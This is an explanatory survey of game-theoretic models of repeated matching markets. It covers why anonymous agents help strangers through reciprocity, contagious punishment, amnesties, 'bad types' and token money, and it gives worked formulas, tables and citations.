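# Reciprocity and altruism in repeated matching markets: why agents serve strangers when the future is discounted

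## Why a stranger has no reason to help

In models of repeated matching markets, members of a population repeatedly meet in random pairs, and one member of each pair can do the other a favour. The favour benefits the receiver more than it burdens the helper, so everyone would be better off if everyone helped. But the helper bears the burden immediately, gets nothing in return at the time and will probably never meet that partner again. Economists use these models to study why people accept money and how communities keep up cooperation without courts, and computer scientists use them to design systems in which users serve one another.

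This problem occurs in real systems. *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (Xu, van der Schaar and Zame, 2011) cites a measurement of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70% of users shared no files. Those users could download whatever the others offered, and uploading would have taken up their time and bandwidth.

### One meeting, and a known number of meetings

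The basic encounter is called a "helping game". In the version that Camera and Gioffrè (2022) analyse in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, a random draw sorts an even number of agents into pairs each round, and a fair coin decides which agent in each pair is the provider and which is the client. Only the provider has a choice. If it helps, it loses c and the client gains b, where b > c > 0. If it refuses, neither gains nor loses anything. Each agent sees only what happens in its own meetings.

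If b were no larger than c, the favour would not be worth doing, and if c were zero or negative, providers would help without inducement. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratio b/c affects behaviour.

Suppose that when a provider helps, the client gains b = 2 and the provider loses c = 1. A provider who helps ends the meeting with −1 and one who refuses ends it with 0, so refusing is better. The provider's beliefs about the client can't change this, because the client has no move to make. Yet before the coin toss assigns their roles, each agent would prefer a population where everybody helps. There it expects to gain 2 half the time and lose 1 half the time, an average of 0.5 per round, compared with 0 where everybody refuses.

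Biologists more often use a two-sided version, the donation game, in which both partners decide at once whether to give up c so that the other gains b. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* gives the payoffs, and refusing is again the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a partner who helps, refusing yields b and helping yields b − c, and against a partner who refuses, refusing yields 0 and helping yields −c. Camera and Gioffrè see an advantage in the one-sided game for experiments, since a subject who gives something up and gets nothing at the same time can see that any reward must come later.

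Any reason to help must therefore lie in later rounds, but repetition alone does not supply one. Suppose the agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten no later reward exists, so every provider refuses. In round nine the providers know that everyone will refuse in round ten whatever happens now, so nobody can reward a favour or punish a refusal, and they refuse as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward unravelling, and it happens with a thousand rounds just as it does with ten. Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun, in *Analyzing Scrip Systems*, point out that it also prevents trade with tokens. A token is worthless after the last round, so nobody will work for one in that round, and by the same steps no trade takes place in any game of fixed length.

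The argument needs a last round that everyone can see coming. Take that away and it has nowhere to start.

### The discount factor

The usual way to remove it is to let the game go on indefinitely and multiply later payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. An agent who will receive 1 in every round, starting with the next, values that stream at δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ), which is 9 when δ = 0.9.

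One can read δ as impatience, meaning that the agent cares less about later rewards, or as the chance that there will be another round. If a game continues after each round with probability 0.9, an agent can expect nine more rounds on average, and a payoff of 1 in each is again worth 9, even if the agent is not impatient. Experimenters use the second reading because they cannot run an infinite game but can end one at random. According to *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games*, subjects have the same preferences under both readings if they maximise expected utility and are risk-neutral.

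People behave somewhat differently depending on how an experiment implements δ. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared four methods. Two of them shrank the payoffs over a fixed number of rounds, then one switched to random termination and the other to a different kind of final game. Subjects responded to future incentives only under the methods that used random termination, and they cooperated most under its standard version.

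Impatience also has a modest bearing on real favours. In *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) had 297 UK adults complete three sessions that combined tests of patience, planning and risk-taking with three games. In each game, a participant could invest in a partner, played by a program, who might later return the favour. Participants who scored higher on at least one measure of patience tended to invest more in each game, although in one game the link narrowly missed statistical significance. All the traits together accounted for only about 5 to 10% of the differences between people. δ matters far more in the models because they leave out nearly all other differences between people.

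With no last round, an agent's best move depends on how the others will respond, so the theory needs a notion of stability. A strategy specifies what an agent does as provider after every history it might have seen. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the field, gives the formal version, in which each agent's expected discounted payoff is at least as high as it would be under any other strategy if the others kept theirs.

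Universal refusal passes this test at every value of δ, because a lone helper only loses c if nobody else will ever help. The conditions below therefore show when help is possible in equilibrium but do not guarantee it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-sided game of cooperation and defection. They found that cooperation was more likely where an equilibrium could support it, but that this support alone did not determine what subjects did.

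### Two partners who keep meeting

In the simplest case, the same two agents meet in every round, and the coin decides each time who provides. Suppose both help until one of them refuses, after which both always refuse.

Now look at the provider's choice in some round where all has gone well. If it helps, it pays c now. In every later round it will be the client with probability q and collect b, or the provider with the same probability and pay c, so it expects q(b − c) per round. Here q is the return rate, the chance per round that an agent who has helped gets to collect the reward for it, and with two fixed partners and a fair coin q = 1/2. The whole future is worth δq(b − c)/(1−δ). If the provider refuses, it saves c now and gets nothing afterwards, and a later change of heart will not bring the partner back. Helping is the better choice when

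c ≤ δq(b − c)/(1−δ)

and dividing by c and rearranging gives

b/c ≥ 1 + (1−δ)/(δq).

At δ = 0.9 and q = 1/2 the last term is 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22, so the benefit has to be at least 1.22 times the cost. That is a mild requirement. Turned round, a favour worth twice its cost needs only δ ≥ 2/3, which is to say a game that lasts three rounds on average. (If both agents could help each other in every round, as in the donation game, q would be 1 and the condition would shrink to b/c ≥ 1/δ.)

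The threat of permanent refusal is credible because an agent gains nothing by helping a partner who has stopped for good, so refusing is the best reply. It is also the harshest threat one partner can make, since it reduces the other's payoff to zero, which an agent can always secure by never helping. So if the condition fails, two agents who can rely only on each other cannot sustain help in every meeting, whatever punishments they use.

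In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random and, as controls, games with a fixed number of rounds. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism.

### The same partners in a crowd

Now suppose the two agents belong to a population of N, with new random pairs each round. Each agent remembers only its own dealings and helps a partner unless one of the two has refused the other before. Only q changes in the derivation. The chance of meeting one particular agent in a given round is 1/(N−1), and the coin makes that agent the provider half the time, so q = 1/(2(N−1)).

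For N = 100 this is 1/198. At δ = 0.9 the condition becomes b/c ≥ 1 + (0.1/0.9) × 198 = 23.

A provider in this population can expect nine more rounds. Over those rounds, it will be the client of the agent it is now matched with an average of 9/198 = 1/22 times. The net gain from a full favour would therefore have to be 22 times c to cover a cost of c today, and few favours bring a gain that large relative to their cost.

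The least b/c at which agents will help when each remembers only its own partners:

| Population N | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 23 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 223 | 21.2 |
| 10,000 | 2,223 | 203 |

Patience helps a great deal, as the right-hand column shows, and a δ of 0.9 is arguably too low for agents who meet several strangers a day. But the population can grow too, and the formula depends essentially on the product of N and 1−δ. For a hundred agents and a favour worth twice its cost, δ must reach 0.995, or roughly 200 expected rounds. Wolitzky argues that for large societies in general it is unnatural to let δ approach 1 while holding N fixed, and that the results for agents who are patient but not patient "in comparison to the population size" look quite different from the classical ones.

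Camera and Gioffrè apply their theory to laboratory games with groups of 4, 8 and 32 and a δ of 0.93. The provider gave up 6 points to help and the client gained 12, so b/c was 2. If subjects had been able to recognise one another and had punished only those who had wronged them, the formula would require a b/c of at least 1.45 in the group of four, 2.05 in the group of eight and 5.67 in the group of 32. Personal punishment could therefore sustain help in the group of four, but not in the larger groups.

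Even this is too optimistic about large populations, because it assumes that agents can recognize each other. In the settings that matter most to Xu and colleagues, online populations of tens or hundreds of thousands, agents are anonymous and cannot look up what a partner did before, so they cannot single out the partners who deserve to be refused. In the limit of an infinite population, q is zero, and no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to give an agent a reason to help.

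Since every pair faces the same condition, the outcome also tends to be all or nothing. In *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, Çelebi (2023) studied cooperation that partners enforce separately in each relationship. When a relationship's value does not depend on the rest of the network, either everyone cooperates in equilibrium or no one does. Intermediate levels of cooperation appear when favours are substitutes, so that each additional relationship is worth less than the last. In the helping game, each relationship's value is independent of the others, and a large population of strangers ends up with no cooperation.

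### Reciprocity and altruism

The reciprocity discussed so far is direct, meaning that A helps B because B may later help A. It fails among strangers because they are so unlikely to meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, A helps B and someone else, C, later helps A. Writers in evolutionary biology often use the term more narrowly, for systems based on reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that these systems interest them because concern for reputation can lead people to help those they are unlikely to meet again. Xu and colleagues use the term broadly, to include payment in tokens.

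With the broader kind of reciprocity, any agent in the population might return the help, so q rises from 1/198 back towards 1/2 and the required ratio falls from 23 towards 1.22. The difficulty is linking C's behaviour to what A did for B when C did not see it.

An altruist serves others whether or not any reward follows. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), a study of markets that run on tokens, uses the term for agents who provide service without requiring payment. Altruism describes an agent's motive, so a self-interested agent who helps because refusing would leave it worse off in the long run is reciprocating, even if an onlooker could not tell it from an altruist.

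There are four main candidates for getting strangers to help.

- Punishment can spread: an agent who has met with a refusal stops helping everyone, so that the damage eventually works its way back to whoever began it.
- A client can hand over a token, an object with no value of its own, which the provider can later spend on a favour from somebody else.
- Partners can consult a record of an agent's past conduct and help only those who have helped others.
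- Agents can have a taste for helping, and one who values a client's benefit at more than c/b of its own will help in a single meeting with no future at all.

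## Punishment that spreads through a community

In a large population, an agent who refuses a favour has little to fear from its victim, since the two will rarely meet again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that other agents may still punish the refusal, even if the victim doesn't know who refused it. The victim stops helping anyone, the agents it turns away do the same, and before long nobody helps the agent who first refused or anyone else. An agent who foresees this may do the favour to prevent it.

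This is the contagion strategy: help everyone until someone refuses to help you, then refuse everyone. An agent who refuses first also goes on refusing. The strategy uses no names and no records, because each agent acts only on what has happened in its own meetings. (Kandori's paper has another result, about agents who carry labels, which belongs to the theory of records.)

### A collapse in a group of four

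Camera and Gioffrè take their payoffs from laboratory games. When a provider refuses to help, it and its client get 8 points each. When it helps, it gets 2 and the client gets 20, so c = 6 and b = 12. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, all start by following the contagion strategy, and then A deviates from it.

1. In round 1, A is B's provider and refuses, which saves it 6 points. In the other pair, C helps D. From now on A and B refuse everyone.
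2. In round 2, A meets C and B meets D. The coin makes A a client, and C, who has seen nothing wrong, helps it. A gains 12 points. B is the provider in the other pair and refuses D.
3. In round 3, D meets C, is the provider, and refuses. All four agents now refuse, and nobody will help again.

A earned 18 points and then nothing more. C never refused anybody but also lost its future favours through D, who had never met A.

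Other pairings and coin tosses would make the collapse faster or slower. When the group has two refusers, they meet each other with probability 1/3, and the refusal does not spread that round. Otherwise each meets an agent who still helps, and passes the refusal on only if the coin makes it the provider. The number of refusers therefore stays at two with probability 1/2, rises to three with probability 1/3 and rises to four with probability 1/6. When only one helper is left, it always meets a refuser and becomes a refuser itself with probability 1/2 each round. Once A has refused, the rest of the collapse takes three and a third rounds on average.

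Camera and Gioffrè write down these chances for any even number of agents in a transition matrix, a table with a row for each possible number of refusers now and a column for each possible number next round. Each entry accounts for how many refusers are randomly paired with helpers and how many of those refusers the coin makes providers. The number of refusers never falls, because nobody goes back to helping. Using the table, they find that effectively no helpers remain by round 10 in groups of 4 and 8, and by round 15 in a group of 32.

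The helping game needed its own proof because Kandori's covers the two-sided game, where punishment works differently. In the two-sided game, both partners act in every meeting, so an agent who has started refusing can protect itself by refusing when its partner does, and it causes every helper it meets to start refusing too. In the helping game, half of the agents are clients in any round, and clients have no move and must accept what the provider gives them. A client who has started refusing can't punish anyone until the coin makes it a provider. While refusers are few, their number therefore grows by about half each round, whereas it would double in the two-sided game.

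### How patient the agents must be

At δ = 0.93, the value in the experiments, A does much better by helping than by refusing. Payoffs here are measured relative to the 8 points that each agent gets when nobody helps. If A helps in round 1, it loses 6 points and then expects an average of 3 points per round for as long as the game lasts. Those later points are worth 3 × 0.93/0.07, or 39.9, so helping yields 33.9 overall. If A refuses, it never loses points by helping, but it gains 12 points only when it is the client of an agent who still helps. With the chances given above, and after discounting, A can expect about three-quarters of one more favour, worth 9.0 points.

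At δ = 0.7 the same sums give 1.0 for helping and 5.1 for refusing, so A would refuse. The two are equal when δ is about 0.81. Camera and Gioffrè call this threshold δ1 and report that it rises with the size of the group. The table compares it with the lowest δ under two other arrangements, for a favour worth twice its cost.

| Group size | Agents punish only those who refused them | Contagion strategy (δ1) | Everyone sees every refusal |
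| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.81 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.933 | 0.87 | 0.667 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 0.92 | 0.667 |

At δ = 0.93, the contagion strategy can support help in all three groups. If everyone could see every refusal, the whole group could punish at once, and the threshold for δ would be 2/3 at any group size, the same as for two partners who always meet.

Punishment that spreads through chance meetings can cross a population of many thousands quickly because the spread compounds. If the number of refusers grows by half each round, it reaches the whole population of N agents after roughly T = log N / log 1.5 rounds, which is 9 rounds for 32 agents, 23 for 10,000 and 34 for a million.

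This gives a rough rule for δ1. Suppose that a refuser enjoys normal service for T rounds and none afterwards. It collects b/2 per round on average over a share 1 − δ^T of its discounted future, while an agent who always helps earns (b − c)/2 per round throughout. Helping is therefore better when

δ^T ≥ c/b.

For b/c = 2 the rule gives 0.82, 0.87 and 0.92 for the three groups, very close to the exact values. It gives about 0.97 for 10,000 agents and about 0.98 for a million. In a population of 10,000, it is enough for agents to expect about 32 more rounds, whereas personal punishment would require them to expect 20,000 rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, give the general conditions. The contagion strategy needs only (1 − δ) log N to be small, whereas enforcement within each pair needs (1 − δ)N to be small. The slow spread of punishment is therefore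 a weak objection, at least if everyone follows the strategy.

### Why a victim might go on helping

The calculations above assumed that B would start refusing others after being refused, but B has a reason to keep helping. If B helps its next client, that agent stays a helper a little longer, and B may later receive a favour because of it. The more patient B is, the more it values this delay. The strategy therefore also requires an upper limit on patience, δ ≤ δ2, above which victims prefer to slow the collapse by continuing to help.

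An equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by being the first to refuse to help. Game theorists usually require a sequential equilibrium here, in which each agent's strategy is also its best choice after events that would not occur if everyone followed the equilibrium. Otherwise, agents might be helping because of a threat that nobody would carry out.

In the group of four with b = 12, c = 6 and δ = 0.93, B passes this test easily. When B is next a provider, the chance is two in three that its client still helps others. Keeping such a client in the helping state is worth about 4.5 points to B, so B gives up 6 points to do a favour and gains 3.0 on average. Even if B did not discount the future at all, the average gain would be only 3.6 points. B refuses at every δ, and δ2 is 1. Camera and Gioffrè find the same for groups of 8 and 32.

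When the benefit rises to five times the cost, δ1 falls to about 0.55, so less patient agents have reason to cooperate. But δ2 also falls, to about 0.84, so four agents with δ = 0.93 can no longer rely on the contagion strategy, although they could when the favour was worth less. The remaining cooperation is now so valuable that a victim would rather preserve it than help to destroy it. In a group of four, δ2 drops below 1 once b/c passes 3.4, and in a group of six, once it passes about 2.75. Camera and Gioffrè prove that δ1 is always smaller than δ2, so for every ratio of benefit to cost the strategy works for some range of δ, though the agents' own δ may fall outside it.

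Kandori dealt with the problem in the two-sided game by assuming that an agent who helps a refuser suffers a large loss. Camera and Gioffrè calculated in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (2014) that a loss of N − 2 times the gain from mutual help, or 998 times the gain for a thousand agents, is enough to make victims punish at any δ. Pei objects in the lecture slides *Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information* (2023) that the loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

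### Letting the community recover

Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) removes both the upper limit and the large losses by softening the punishment. After each round, all agents see the same random number. If it is high enough, every refuser goes back to helping; otherwise, the punishment continues.

Suppose that after each round the punishment continues with probability r and otherwise ends in an amnesty. Everyone helps again after an amnesty, however far the refusals had spread, so a victim deciding whether to slow the contagion by helping need only consider the rounds before the next one. The same is true of an agent tempted to refuse first. Both therefore discount each successive round by δr instead of δ, and the conditions for deterring a first refusal and for making victims spread the punishment become δ1 ≤ δr ≤ δ2. The community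 can choose r to satisfy both conditions however patient its members are. In the example with b/c = 5 and δ = 0.93, any r from 0.59 to 0.90 works, which means an amnesty has a chance of between 10% and 41% each round. If amnesties were more likely than that, the expected punishment would be too short to deter the first refusal.

Ellison then showed that very patient agents do not need the lottery. They can divide the rounds among several separate games. With four games, rounds 1, 5, 9, ... belong to one game and rounds 2, 6, 10, ... to another, and an agent who is refused in one game punishes only in that game. Since the next round of the same game is four rounds away, the discount factor within it is δ⁴, or 0.75 when δ = 0.93, which lies inside the range from 0.55 to 0.84. Camera and Gioffrè used this idea in *Beyond Grim* (2018), where agents who have turned refuse only at regular intervals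 and help in between. They proved for the two-sided game that such punishments can support full cooperation at any δ if the gain from refusing is small enough.

An amnesty also helps cooperation survive mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Kandori's view that under contagion "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and that a little noise destroys cooperation completely. In the group of four, a single slip would permanently end all help within a few rounds. Ellison studied agents who are each independently forced to refuse with some small probability every round. With the public lottery, they still help in almost every meeting as long as slips are rare and δ is high. Without it, cooperation eventually breaks down, but Pei notes that payoffs can still come close to those of full cooperation if the agents are very patient and slips are very rare.

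The drawback is that the lottery must be public, so agents who otherwise see only their own meetings must all see the same number at the same time. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory or on a website but harder in a scattered population.

### When punishing costs something

In the helping game, an agent who punishes immediately saves c, but in many markets punishing brings no such saving. In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) study sellers who can work hard or slack and buyers who can choose an expensive product or a cheap one. If the seller works hard and the buyer chooses the expensive product, each gets 2. If the seller slacks instead, it gets 3 and the buyer gets −1. A buyer who chooses the cheap product gets 1 if the seller works hard and 0 if it slacks.

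Suppose there are ten sellers and ten buyers, and a buyer meets a slacking seller in round 1. The other nine sellers are still working hard. If the buyer keeps buying the expensive product in round 2, it expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If it switches to the cheap one as a punishment, it expects 0.9 and risks causing a hard-working seller to start slacking. So it won't punish, whatever δ is, and the threat of punishment isn't credible. Deb and González-Díaz prove that plain contagion cannot support good behaviour in every round of this game when there are more than two agents on each side.

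Their remedy is to delay the punishment. In a long opening phase, sellers work hard, and a buyer who meets a slacker keeps choosing the expensive product. In a shorter middle phase, sellers are allowed to slack while buyers still choose the expensive product. After that, everyone behaves well forever. A buyer who met a slacker early on starts to punish only when the middle phase begins. By then it believes that the slacker has been slacking since round 1 and has cheated nearly all the other buyers too. Most of them are about to punish, so one more punisher will hardly change anything, and the cheap product is now the better choice. The construction needs agents who are patient enough, a population that is not too small, and a one-round game with a strict equilibrium, meaning one where each side would lose by deviating alone.

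Deb and González-Díaz describe their strategies as plausible, but it is hard to imagine a real market going through the three phases on schedule. Deb, González-Díaz and Renault (2016) had already covered general games in *Uniform folk theorems in repeated anonymous random matching games*, using a different notion of equilibrium.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) contains the broadest positive result so far. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient agents can sustain, in some equilibrium, practically any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each agent more than it could secure alone. Here the agents are anonymous, see only their own meetings, and have no records, messages or public lottery. Some pairs may meet more often than others. The only restriction on the game itself is full dimensionality, which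 means roughly that agents' payoffs do not all have to move together, so one agent can be rewarded without rewarding another equally. In the helping game, a fixed number of self-interested strangers can therefore, in principle, keep up cooperation if they are patient enough. The result assumes, however, that all of them are self-interested and know that the others are.

### An agent who never helps

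Ellison thought this assumption was the real weakness. He observed that a single "crazy" player who always refuses would defeat contagious strategies, and that it is implausible for a large population to have no such player. An amnesty lets everyone go back to helping with confidence after a slip, but it does not solve this problem. If some agents never help, an agent who has met many refusals may conclude that such agents are common and see no point in starting again.

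Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that the problem extends beyond the contagion strategy. If some agents are "bad types" who refuse in every meeting, and nobody knows exactly how many there are, then in a large enough anonymous population self-interested agents almost always refuse as well, in every equilibrium and at every δ.

When a self-interested agent copies a bad type, the others experience exactly what they would if the population contained one more bad type. If the number of bad types is likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120, for example, one more makes almost no difference to what the others expect to see, so they cannot respond in a way that would hurt the imitator. The imitator saves c at every opportunity and loses almost nothing.

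The earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, has a formula for how bad things get. For the donation game, it works out as

average payoff / payoff when everyone helps ≤ (b/c) × Δ,

where the average is over the self-interested agents and Δ measures how much the probabilities of the various numbers of bad types shift when one more is added. If each agent is bad independently with the same small probability, Δ is close to 1/√(2πn), with n the expected number of bad types.

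With 10,000 agents, 1% of them bad on average, and a favour worth twice its cost, n = 100, Δ is about 0.04, and the self-interested agents can get at most 8% of what full cooperation would give them. With a million agents, the limit is 0.8%. Greater patience does not raise the limit, because δ does not appear in the formula. This is a much more serious objection than slowness, since there is almost no cooperation even though 99% of the population would gladly cooperate.

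Cooperation breaks down here because the number of bad types is uncertain. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, the population could eventually notice a 101st, and Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that cooperation would then be possible, though they do not prove it. They also mention that their bound rules nothing out if everyone knows that the number is even. Neither case seems likely in a real crowd of strangers.

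Small groups do better because they may contain no bad types. Under the contagion strategy, very patient agents cooperate forever if their group has no bad types, and get almost nothing if it has even one. If each agent is bad with probability ε, and the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size is about 1/ε. At ε = 1%, the best size is about 100, and 37% of such groups would have no bad types. Strangers might therefore gain by splitting into smaller groups even if they were perfectly patient. In the older accounts, which Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast with their own, people keep to small groups because they are not patient enough to cooperate in large ones.

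Agents benefit less than one might hope from being able to recognise each other. They could shun bad types individually, but each meeting reveals only whether one partner helped, and information about who refused whom spreads slowly through conduct alone. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation still fails when (1 − δ)√N is large. For 10,000 agents √N is 100, so cooperation probably fails if agents expect only a few dozen more rounds. If there are no bad types but every agent makes a mistake with some fixed probability each round, cooperation fails when (1 − δ) times the fourth root of N is large. This qualifies Ellison's result on mistakes, which holds for a fixed population and a δ close enough to 1.

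Communication can restore cooperation in large populations in their model. If partners can compare lists of agents who have refused before they decide what to do, bad types become known in roughly log N rounds, and cooperation is again possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, find a similar limit in games where the signals about each agent's conduct are noisy. If the rate at which agents discount the future is large relative to the amount of information per head that the monitoring can carry, agents in every equilibrium behave almost as if there were no future.

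## How a single token can pay for a favour

Contagion deters refusal by threatening a later punishment. A token, such as a plastic chip or an electronic credit, pays the provider immediately, and nobody has to recognise anyone or remember anything. In *Memory-Based Mechanisms for Economic Agents*, Dollberg and Zohar (2017) describe money as an encoding of the debt that society owes to an agent who has served others.

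### From three goods to one token

The model comes from search theory, a branch of economics in which buyers and sellers have to find each other through chance meetings. Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, studied agents who each make one good and want another, meet in pairs, and require immediate payment. Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017), in *Liquidity*, a survey of the field, present the model with three types of agent. Type 1 wants good 1 and makes good 2, type 2 wants good 2 and makes good 3, and type 3 wants good 3 and makes good 1. No two types want each other's products, so some agents must accept a good they don't want. Type 1, for instance, can trade good 2 to type 2 for good 3, then trade good 3 to type 3 for good 1. In these trades, good 3 acts as money. Which goods become money depends partly on their storage costs and partly on what agents expect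 others to accept. Kiyotaki and Wright found that an object nobody wants for itself can also become money.

A simpler model followed in *Search for a Theory of Money* (1990, published 1993). In the published version, production took no effort, but an agent holding money could not produce, so anyone who accepted money gave up the chance to barter. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, make production require effort. If no two agents ever want each other's products, barter is impossible and the model becomes the helping game played with tokens.

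### What a token is worth

Suppose a fraction m of a very large population holds one token each and the rest hold none. In each round an agent is a client with probability ρ, a provider with the same probability, and idle otherwise. (In the helping game so far, everyone had a partner in every round and ρ was 1/2.) A client with a token offers it in return for a favour. A provider without a token accepts it and does the favour, but a provider that already has one refuses because nobody can hold two. Tokens only change hands, so m stays constant.

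Let V1 be the discounted value of everything an agent can expect from now on if it starts the round with a token, and V0 the same for an agent without one. Then

V1 = ρ(1−m)(b + δV0) + [1 − ρ(1−m)]δV1

V0 = ρm(−c + δV1) + (1 − ρm)δV0

An agent with a token becomes a client with probability ρ, and its provider has no token with probability 1−m. If both happen, the agent gains b and starts the next round without a token; otherwise it keeps its token. An agent without a token becomes a provider with probability ρ, and its client has a token to pay with with probability m. If both happen, the agent loses c and starts the next round with a token.

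Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V1 − V0 = ρ(1−m)b + ρmc + δ(1−ρ)(V1 − V0)

and therefore

V1 − V0 = ρ[(1−m)b + mc] / [1 − δ(1−ρ)].

A provider should serve if the token, which it can use from the next round on, is worth at least what the work costs, or δ(V1 − V0) ≥ c. Putting in the expression above and collecting the terms in b leaves

b/c ≥ 1 + (1−δ)/(δρ(1−m)).

*Equilibrium selection in a fundamental model of money* (Araujo and Guimarães, 2011) has this condition with ρ = 1, because its agents choose each round whether to look for service or for work.

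With δ = 0.9, ρ = 1/2 and m = 1/2, the last term is 0.1/0.225, so the benefit must be at least 1.44 times the cost. For a favour with b = 2 and c = 1, V1 is 1.93 and V0 is 0.57. A token earned today is worth 0.9 × (V1 − V0), or about 1.23, which exceeds the provider's cost of 1, so the provider serves. The client is willing to give up the token because the favour is worth 2.

The one-token limit does no harm in this example. A second token would take so long to spend that it would be worth only 0.85, so an agent allowed to earn one would decline. At δ = 0.99 the agent would want a second token, and the limit would start to matter.

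### The wait

The condition is the same as for two fixed partners, with the return rate q equal to ρ(1−m), the chance per round that a holder is a client and meets a provider who wants its token. In the example q is 1/4, so a holder waits four rounds on average before it can spend its token.

The condition also follows from how long the holder waits to spend its token. The chance that it does so exactly n rounds from now is q(1−q)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each of these chances by δⁿ and adding them up gives δq/(1 − δ(1−q)), which is 0.69 in the example. The provider therefore gives up c today for a favour with a present value of 0.69b, which is worthwhile when b/c is above 1/0.69, or about 1.44. The provider could refuse now and earn a token later, but if the exchange is worthwhile, it's better to make it sooner.

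With tokens, the required b/c does not depend on the size of the population. At this δ it is 1.44, whether there are a hundred thousand agents or a million. Without tokens, it was 23 at the same δ in a population of only 100, where agents remember only their own partners.

Agents who never help also do much less damage than they did under contagion. Each can spend the token it started with, if it had one, and then gets nothing. Suppose they make up 1% of the population and there are still half as many tokens as agents. The tokens all end up with the other 99%, a holder meets a willing provider 49% of the time instead of 50%, and the required ratio rises from 1.44 to 1.45. An agent that imitates the ones who never help loses its next favour, whereas in Sugaya and Wolitzky's populations, which have no tokens, it would lose almost nothing.

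### Patience, supply and the frequency of meetings

The first row of the table shows the example, and each later row changes one number in it. The last column gives the share of meetings in which a favour takes place.

| δ | m | ρ | Average wait to spend (rounds) | Least b/c | Favours per meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.44 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.00 | 25% |
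| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.04 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.22 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 3.22 | 25% |

Increasing the token supply always makes agents less willing to work for a token, because holders have more trouble finding a provider who still wants one. The economy produces equally few favours whether 10% or 90% of agents hold tokens, but at 90% it functions only if favours are far more valuable. For any given favour, there is a token supply above which nobody will work for a token. If b/c is 2 and δ and ρ are as in the first row, that limit is 78% of the population.

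Rare meetings do the same harm as too many tokens. An agent who is a client in one round out of ten waits as long to spend a token, on average, as one who is a client every other round in a population where nine in ten providers already have a token.

### Three meetings in four go to waste

A favour takes place only when the client has a token and the provider has none. If a fraction m of agents hold a token, the chance of this under random matching is m(1−m), which is highest at one quarter, when m = 1/2. At that value, the client has no token in half of all meetings. In another quarter, both agents have one, and the provider has no use for a second. Agents in the example gain 0.125 per round on average, compared with 0.5 if everybody always helped.

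Favours may take place in fewer than a quarter of meetings. If a favour is worth only 1.3 times its cost, nobody will work for a token once more than 26% of agents hold one, and at 26% favours take place in 19% of meetings. Rupert and colleagues therefore put the best supply at one half or the highest supply at which agents will still work for a token, whichever is smaller.

Lagos and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. Some providers refuse because they already have a token, and letting agents hold several would reduce these refusals. Some clients have no token, which is harder to fix while partners meet at random, because an agent can always have to spend several times in a row with no chance to earn. This second problem disappears if agents can choose whom to meet. If half the population held tokens, each holder could seek out an agent without one, every meeting would end in a favour,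 and the required b/c would fall to 1/δ.

Dollberg and Zohar asked whether another rule could do better with the same two states, such as one that sometimes lets a client keep its token after being served. Based on simulations and partial results, they conjecture that none can. This is unproven, but it suggests that the waste comes from how little one token can record rather than from the rule for passing it on.

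Each trade also loses some value when client and provider bargain over how much service one token buys, as they do in Rupert and colleagues' model. The provider does less than would be best for the population as a whole, because it works now and can only spend the token later. The shortfall disappears when agents don't discount the future.

### Why anyone accepts a worthless object

The derivation assumed that every provider without a token will work for one. Suppose instead that only a share a of them will. The holder's chance of spending in a given round falls to ρ(1−m)a, and the condition becomes

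b/c ≥ 1 + (1−δ)/(δρ(1−m)a).

For b/c = 2 and the other numbers as before, this holds when a is at least 0.44. An agent who expects more than 44% of such providers to accept tokens should accept them too, and one who expects fewer should refuse. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are therefore both equilibria, each sustained by everyone expecting it. At a = 0 no favour is valuable enough to make a token worth earning, so an economy without trade is an equilibrium at every value of δ, b and c.

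There is a third equilibrium, in which exactly 44% of providers accept and agents are indifferent, but it is implausible. If slightly more providers accepted, everyone would want to accept, and if slightly fewer did, no one would.

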